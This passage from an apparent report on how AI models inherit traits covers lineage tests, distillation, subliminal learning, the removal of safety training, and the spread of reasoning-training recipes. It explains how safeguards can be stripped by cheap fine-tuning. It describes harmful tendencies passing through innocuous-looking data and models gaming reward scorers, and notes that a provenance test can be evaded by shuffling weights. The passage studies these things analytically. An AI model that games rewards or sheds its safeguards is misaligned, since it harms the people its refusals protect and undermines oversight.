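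Directed change also affects how much selection can do later. If every child's description is half as long as its parent's, families keep the same ranking by length, but the differences between them are halved. Differences in listed languages disappear entirely if every derivative ends up listing only English.

The study's main weakness is that it measures metadata rather than behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence label without changing its weights, or train it to answer every dangerous request without updating any labels. The results are therefore good evidence about how developers label and document their models, but only indirect evidence about what the models do. The trees are also incomplete, because they depend on developers naming the parent model. They treat different sizes of one release, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, as unrelated.

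### Testing for common descent in the weights

Where nobody has recorded a model's parent, its weights may reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the order of the thousands of small computing units in each layer of a language model. Swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the output, so their order is arbitrary. The random starting weights set this order, and normal training does not shuffle it. In a fine-tuned model, the unit most like the parent's 17th unit should therefore still be the 17th, whereas in an unrelated model it could be anywhere.

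The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and calculate how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairing follows the original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two members of a pair.
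4. Convert r into a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

With five units, a fine-tuned copy should give the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so every d is zero and r is 1. An unrelated model might give 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, for which the squared differences add up to 22 and r is −0.1. Five units would fall into the right order by chance once in 120 times, but a match across thousands of units in each of 32 layers is not plausibly due to chance.

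Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama models with 7 billion weights. It correctly classified all 210 pairs of these models, 69 of which were related. In comparisons with Llama 2, p-values for related models were below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format to represent, while those for unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The test still clearly detected the ancestry of one derivative, Llemma, after 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

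The first version of the test is easy to evade by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its units, which doesn't change how the model behaves but makes it look unrelated to the original. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which compares two sets of weights that feed the same units. Any shuffle that preserves the model's behaviour should have to move both sets together, so if two models are related, both sets should still pair up their units in the same way. This version also separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it worked when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It can also trace parts of models, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first version's, its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

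Both versions need the weights, so they can't be used on closed models. They can show that two models are related, but not which is the parent or whether the two are siblings. They also miss heredity through outputs or recipes. A student model that started from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, however much it learned from the teacher's answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data by the same method from different random starts, the tests found no relationship.

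### Inferring descent from what models write

Methods that compare models' outputs can include closed models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted the techniques biologists use to reconstruct family trees from genes, calculating the distance between models from the similarity of their outputs. The resulting trees of 111 open and 45 closed models reproduced known relationships satisfactorily, and the distances also predicted scores on standard tests. *LLM DNA* (2025) summarises each model's behaviour as a short list of numbers, and its tree of 305 models includes previously undocumented relationships.

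Models can write alike without one descending from the other. Zhu and colleagues measured how far several models' predictions of the next token differed from Llama 2's. The original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, was closer to Llama 2 than any of four models fine-tuned from Llama 2 were. CodeLlama, a derivative for programming, was also further from Llama 2 than Amber, a model from a different organisation, was. So a derivative's weights can clearly show its ancestry even when it behaves less like its parent than an unrelated model does, at least by this measure.

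Distance on an output-based tree may also be a poor guide to other kinds of behaviour. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used 30 models to test whether those close together on PhyloLM's measure tend to give the same wrong answers. The average correlation across ten tests was 0.017 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.073), indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could run PhyloLM only with chat-style prompts, and Yax and colleagues had already found that chat models and models that continue a text need separate analysis. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, but it is a reason to measure a trait directly instead of assuming that close relatives share it.

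### How concentrated ancestry has become

Few base models leave many descendants, and the leading family has changed quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted the derivatives uploaded each month, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and files that merely repackage a model to run on personal computers. In January 2024, 58% of new derivatives came from European models, mainly Mistral's. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% that August. Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Llama had fallen to 11%.

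Qwen models were the source of 69% of the new derivatives in February 2026, so two of those derivatives chosen at random would have a 48% chance (0.69²) of both coming from Qwen. But the Qwen family includes many separately released models, 66 in the Qwen3 series alone, so two Qwen derivatives need not share any inherited weights. Ancestry is therefore much more concentrated when measured by a lab's model family than by individual weight file.

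Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in summer 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama, and developers were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day. Google's models had 82,506, a much higher number relative to Qwen than in Lambert and Brand's monthly figures, probably because Hugging Face's totals include derivatives of older Google models that Lambert and Brand did not track.

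The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in more convenient forms, many of them Alibaba's Qwen models. Counting only immediate parents would credit Unsloth with descendants whose traits come mostly from Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues avoid this in some of their analyses by tracing each derivative back to its base model. In their data, three organisations that mostly repackage models received over 22% of downloads of recent models.

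Longpre and colleagues also show that concentration can fall. Their records cover 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of open models, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40 and 60% of cumulative downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers began adapting image generators. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, when Qwen and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, grew popular. A new kind of model can evidently disrupt an established pattern of ancestry within a year or two.

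### American products with Chinese ancestors

All these counts depend on public uploads, so they miss the derivatives that companies make for their own use. Two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating some of these in April 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026) and published their findings on November 20. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees found that American companies large and small choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

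Airbnb, for example, runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of them is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises customer support cases. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so the models gained these descendants without a sale.

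In the foreword to the report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee warn that developers can rename a model and reuse it in new products, which then inherit its training and behaviour with no sign of where the model came from. The chairmen are right that this descent is hard to trace, because a company need not publish a parent tag for a private derivative, and testing the weights requires access to them. Among other measures, the committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

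The claim about inherited behaviour is less certain. Some behaviour surely passes on, but the comparisons with Llama 2 show that fine-tuning can make a model very different from its parent. Testing would be needed to show whether a particular tendency of Qwen's survives in Airbnb's assistant, and the result may differ from one tendency to the next.

### What a derivative keeps and what it loses

A quantized model usually keeps nearly all of its parent's behaviour, apart from small rounding errors. An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model. Fine-tuning has less predictable effects, but it usually preserves most of the parent's general knowledge and command of language, which took a great deal of training to acquire. Llama 2, for instance, learned from about two trillion tokens.

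Safety training is much easier to lose. Developers normally wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they use far fewer examples than the base model learned from. This mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge, which stays in the weights. A short period of further training can therefore undo the refusals while leaving the model as capable as before. A developer can also undo them by accident, by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it always complies.

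In the House report, the chairmen write that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The chairmen write that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

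The price of removing safeguards does not measure how completely they disappear or how often developers remove them. To estimate how heritable refusal is, researchers would have to give the same dangerous requests to many parent models, their derivatives and unrelated models. They would also need to separate deliberate removal from accidental loss, since the two could occur at very different rates.

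Even if developers rarely remove safeguards deliberately, the effects can be widespread. Once one developer has published a version without safeguards, others can copy it exactly without repeating the work, and models fine-tuned from it will start without safeguards too. This resembles the self-copying machine in the reply to Yudkowsky, where a mutation disabled the circuit that halted replication. Unlike that machine, the stripped model doesn't copy itself, so it spreads only as far as people choose to download it and build on it.

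## Inheritance through outputs: training on a rival's answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, but customers can still collect the text those models write. A rival can train its own model (the student) on text from the private model (the teacher), which is called distillation, and so copy the private model without having its weights.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

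A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If trainers can see all the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match them:

1. Both models read the same text up to some point.
2. Each calculates its probabilities for the next token.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
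4. Gradient descent changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

A standard choice of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the two models' probabilities match exactly. Suppose that after "My favourite animal is the", the teacher gives cat 60%, dog 30% and owl 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is about 0.09. Reducing it raises the student's probability for cat and lowers those for dog and owl, so training on a single position in the text corrects all three.

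A rival's customer normally sees only the word that the teacher picked. If that word is "cat", the loss is −log q(cat), and training raises the student's probability for cat without revealing that the teacher preferred dog to owl. This is ordinary fine-tuning, just as if a person had written the text. Averaged over enough answers, this loss differs from the full one only by a constant, so both are minimized by the same student. But learning the teacher's probabilities from text takes many more answers. Estimating the teacher's 60% with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,400 answers to the same prompt (0.6 × 0.4/0.01²).

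In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used both methods to pass on a preference for a particular animal. In the full-probability version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position. A few hundred different texts, each reused several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. This method also needed fewer training steps than training on the teacher's text.

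A lab can use the teacher's full probabilities when the teacher is its own model or an open-weight one. This is harder if the models divide text into different tokens, because their probabilities then refer to different vocabularies. With a closed rival, a lab usually has to rely on text. Besides final answers, that text can include reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before it answers, and agent traces, which record the actions it takes with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A teacher can also grade a student's attempts, which passes on its standards but not its wording.

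### The 2023 finding that style passed more easily than ability

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT seemed to work very well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

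On standard tests of exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout but not its accuracy. The crowd workers could see the style at a glance, but checking accuracy takes time and expertise. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

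Narrower imitation was far more successful. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge. Students trained on these improved greatly on the test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Almost any answer shows the teacher's style, but a particular piece of knowledge shows only in answers on the relevant subject. So a trait's heritability through outputs depends on how often it shows in the outputs that the student's developers collect.

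Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation. Their imitation models were trained on about a thousandth as much text from ChatGPT as from their original training data, so they could hardly have acquired most of ChatGPT's knowledge.

### What reasoning traces have passed on since

That conclusion was reasonable for the small models and casual conversations of 2023, but models can learn more from worked solutions than it suggested. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model that reasons at length before it answers. The lab fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1's development.

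DeepSeek also trained one of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning without the traces. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt problems and changes its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. From the scores we can estimate the imitation rate, the share of the gap to the teacher that a student closes by copying. The last column uses the reinforcement-learning score as the starting point.

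| Test | Qwen with reinforcement learning | Qwen with R1's traces | R1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| General mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |

Copying therefore closed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap in one round of fine-tuning. The student had two parents. Its weights, and with them most of its general knowledge, came from Qwen, and much of its way of solving problems came from R1.

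A lab copying a rival would probably do less well than DeepSeek, which had unrestricted access to its own model and could select complete, correct traces. Some companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The student models in 2023 also started from weaker base models, so the kind of training text does not explain all of the improvement.

Labs now also seek agent traces, for skills such as fixing software over many steps. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported in February 2026 that they had used plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate a team of agents on programming problems. Agent skills are also among the main targets listed in the American accusations of 2026. Those accusations describe what labs collected but don't measure how much their models improved.

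### Hidden traits in unrelated text

Everything so far concerns traits that a reader could find in the teacher's text. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also inherit traits that its training text does not seem to express, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment had four steps:

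1. The researchers instructed a teacher to love owls.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They threw out any reply containing anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal.

The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named owls in about 12% of its answers before this training and in over 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies also carried over. When a teacher with such tendencies wrote correct solutions to mathematics problems, students trained on those solutions gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

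A theorem in the paper helps explain how this can happen. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it as showing that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

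Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the input.

In a simple example, the teacher and student start as identical models with two weights, both 0. Each model's output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Training gives the teacher weights of 0.2 and 0.1. For the inputs 1 and 1, the teacher's output is then 0.3 and the student's is 0. A gradient step toward the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises both of the student's weights to 0.15. For the inputs 1 and 0, which the student never trained on, its output is now 0.15, close to the teacher's 0.2. In a large model, the weights that produce numbers also help produce remarks about animals, so training on one can change the other.

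The theorem covers a single small step and concerns weights, so it does not guarantee that any particular behaviour will pass on. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Otherwise, the table J that describes the teacher's change differs from the one that governs the student's training, and the product can be negative. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, too, traits generally failed to pass between models with different bases.

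In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) explain the limit by suggesting that an instruction to love owls shifts a model's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, so the numbers can convey the preference only to a model with the same connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the signal. The result supports their explanation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that noise is the only carrier.

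Even when teacher and student have identical base models, the inherited trait can also differ from the original. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of answers. Students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, so the topic passed on much more reliably than the attitude. By contrast, students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

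### Whether hidden traits pass between rivals

Rival labs train their own base models, so the shared-weights limit largely determines how much one lab's models could inherit from another's without the lab noticing. Several groups tested this limit in 2026.

An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) call a steering vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, they found that students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar shift. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the students no longer acquired the preference.

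They then compared Alibaba's Qwen with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding a model's own steering vector generally made it better at predicting text from its own biased version. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a biased Qwen wrote. The same preference seems to affect each model's numbers differently, so one model's numbers do little to pass the preference to the other.

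Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's hidden preference can pass to a student even when the two models differ, though usually much less than between identical models. They trained many pairs of small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and some of the preference passed under every condition. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from unbiased teachers. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded every control's, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

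| Teacher and student bases | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

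The medians leave out the students that did not exceed every control, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. The effect was much stronger in a few cases, including a rise of 61 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights, so the numbers may not hold for commercial models.

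The preference passed much more readily when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. It passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. But that method shows the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, most of the effect disappeared. A rival that sees only text does not receive these probabilities, so the weaker results in the table are a better guide to inheritance between competing labs.

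Hidden traits can also pass between different base models through the selection of meaningful text. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Logit-linear selection*, a method that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines, measures how much an instruction such as "love owls" would strengthen a teacher's preference for the better answer in each pair. It then keeps only the pairs with the largest increase. Students with other base models acquire the trait from these pairs, although each answer looks innocuous. Unlike lists of numbers, ordinary sentences have meanings that different models share, so they can carry the trait from one base to another.

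The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in a small Pythia model. The wording around a question also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when they left those instructions out. A rival would normally deploy its student with different instructions from those used in training.

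A lab that trains on a rival's answers is therefore likely to inherit mainly what those answers show, such as methods of reasoning, coding habits and style. Hidden traits matter more within a lab, where successive versions often share a base model. They could also matter between unconnected companies if both fine-tune the same Qwen model and one trains on the other's outputs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and distillation between different models to future work, so it is still uncertain how much leading labs inherit hidden traits from one another.

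Egan and colleagues developed a way to look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one base model on a single teacher's answers, each copy on an unrelated task, and look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy, since a hidden trait should appear in all of them while skills vary with the task. The method recovered preferences for particular animals that teachers had passed on through such tasks. It requires access to the weights and control over the training, so a lab could use it on its own student model but an outsider could not.

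### How much copying has taken place

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) is the most detailed public account of one company's losses. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three sought reasoning, coding or agent skills, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

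When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Training and releasing a student takes much longer than a day, but the switch shows how quickly a copier can change parents. In the Price equation, a teacher that rivals abandon this quickly has few further descendants through outputs, even if its weights never change.

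In September, a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused labs. It described distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies also identified the parents of particular models. They allege, for example, that Moonshot AI used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2.

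According to the advisory, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 drew on twelve models from four American companies. If so, they had no single parent and may have inherited something closer to a mixture of their teachers' traits. But the list cannot describe the original R1, released in January 2025, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. Both releases also came after the period the advisory gives for the copying. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but as it stands their account does not reliably show which models DeepSeek's learned from.

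If the agencies are right about Alibaba, some open models also descend partly from closed ones. They write that in late 2025 Alibaba used outputs from Claude and GPT-5 to improve, among other things, its models' conversations with customers. If an American company later fine-tuned one of those Qwen models for customer support, its model would have indirectly inherited some of Claude's or GPT-5's habits. Neither the weights nor a parent tag on Hugging Face would reveal this inheritance.

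Chinese documents provide evidence that does not depend on American accusations. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

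China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it was published. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run *Global Times*, also say that the advisory contained no evidence.

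The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and notes that labs routinely distil their own models. The Chinese labs may still have broken their terms of access, but whether they did matters little for heredity. If American and Chinese labs all train on one another's outputs, traits can spread in both directions, and a model may inherit traits that originated with an earlier model from its own lab.

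### How much ability came from rivals

None of these accounts establishes how much of a student's ability came from its teachers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

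The volume of data alone does not show how much the exchanges could improve a model. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. That is too little to replace ordinary training, and similar to the proportion in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments. But DeepSeek's results with R1 show that a relatively small number of carefully chosen reasoning traces can greatly improve a strong base model. Exchanges with agents may also be far longer than 1,000 tokens.

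Clearly measuring how much a model inherits from a rival's outputs would require training the same base model twice, once with those outputs and once with the best available substitute. Each trait would need its own comparison, since the imitation rate for mathematics may differ from the rate for programming or for refusing dangerous requests. Only the labs that trained models such as Kimi K3 have the materials to do this.

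Refusals show why the inheritance of each trait needs a separate estimate. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a lab that collects coding answers will see few refusals and can discard those it does see. A student could learn to refuse if its developers included enough examples of refusals. The developers' choice of questions therefore filters what the student inherits, passing on useful skills and leaving out other traits.

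### What slows copying down

Contracts are one obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, though OpenAI makes some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The scale of the alleged copying suggests that such rules have limited effect on companies in other countries, although they may deter companies that could easily be taken to court.

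Providers also try to detect requests that look like attempts to collect training data, and they can then close the accounts responsible. Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would do this without making the product worse for legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies publish results showing how well this works.

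Altering answers to hinder distillation is difficult because an answer that helps a customer solve a problem can usually help a student model learn to solve it. The provider also has to identify distillers correctly, or it will give worse answers to honest customers. Where the method works, the student still inherits from its teacher, but less faithfully. It might also copy the alterations, and so acquire errors that the teacher does not normally make.

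A lab can also decide not to copy. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the labs accused in the American advisory. A ban may not keep out every trace of rivals' models, because people post chatbots' answers online and any lab that trains on recent web pages will probably include some of them.

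The founder, Zhang Yiming, defended the policy at a staff meeting in July 2026. 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, relays an account from two employees, first published by *The Information*. Zhang said that ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals. Employees regard the refusal to distil as one reason its language models lag behind those of other Chinese labs, and said the internal argument over distillation grew more heated whenever a Chinese rival released a strong open model. This suggests that abstaining puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage, but it is weak evidence of how large the disadvantage is, since ByteDance differs from its rivals in other ways too.

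## Inheritance through people and published recipes

A lab that refuses to distil, as ByteDance did, can still inherit from its rivals by learning how they train their models. Its engineers read about a method, hear about it or bring it from a previous job, then apply it using the lab's own data and computers.

Recipes reach other labs in four main ways:

- Papers and technical reports describe the method, sometimes with the settings that make it work.
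- Released code lets another team run the same procedure, and it contains details that papers leave out.
- A rival's product shows what is possible. Its price, its speed and the time it spends on a hard problem also give clues to how it works.
- Staff who change employer bring what they remember and what they have learned to do.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists gossip between researchers and "four minute mile" effects among the ways that labs learn from each other. In a "four minute mile" effect, one lab makes a breakthrough, and others put people to work on it because they now know it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

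Engineers can write down an equation, a list of training stages or a piece of code. They find it much harder to write down how to tell which results from small experiments will hold in a large model, or how to recognise a training run that is about to fail. They also rarely have a reason to publish the ideas that didn't work. This know-how travels mostly with people, and replacing it seems to take a lot of computing. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. A complete recipe would save them many of those experiments, though some presumably test the labs' own new ideas.

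### Reasoning training, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm with teaching the model to reason productively. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, as Willison reported at the time in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Rivals therefore could not simply collect the reasoning as training data. In a talk OpenAI posted that October, three of its researchers described how the model breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its own errors.

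Outsiders therefore knew the goal, the general method and the fact that it worked. They still had to find out what to reward, which algorithm to use and whether the model needed to see worked examples first.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, 69 days after o1. It released the finished R1 on January 20, 2025, with downloadable weights and a report, *DeepSeek-R1*, that answered all three questions. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned without any worked examples, in four repeated steps:

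1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. Fixed rules score each answer. They check whether the final result is correct, or whether the program passes its tests, and whether the reasoning is in the required format.
3. A formula compares each answer's reward r with those of the other answers in its group: A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in answers with a negative A less likely. A limit called the clip ratio restricts how much one update can change a token's probability.

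Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The older standard algorithm trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict an answer's reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

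In each of its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero answered 32 questions about 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the full R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

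The report also describes how a model can learn to exploit the flaws of another neural network that scores its answers, instead of improving. DeepSeek avoided such scorers for reasoning problems and used them for general requests only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Papers often omit this sort of knowledge, which can help other labs avoid an expensive mistake.

### What the other labs had to rediscover

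DeepSeek brought the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 47% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone, but it published neither its training data nor its training code, and the result proved hard to reproduce. *DAPO* (March 2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that a first attempt at applying GRPO to the same model reached only 30%. After several changes to the method, the team reached 50% in about half as many steps as DeepSeek had used.

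One of the changes was to leave out questions that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong, because the model learns nothing when every answer to a question has the same reward. Another was to loosen the clip ratio. The first version of DeepSeek's report included the clip ratio in a formula without giving its value. A later and fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the ratio as crucial and says that a low value harms performance. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had to discover this for itself, but later teams could learn it from the code and data that the team published.

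| Date | Model or method | What its developers disclosed about reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | That it used large-scale reinforcement learning |
| November 2024 | Previews from DeepSeek and Alibaba | Very little |
| December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Very little |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm, rewards and stages |
| January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | Algorithm and rewards |
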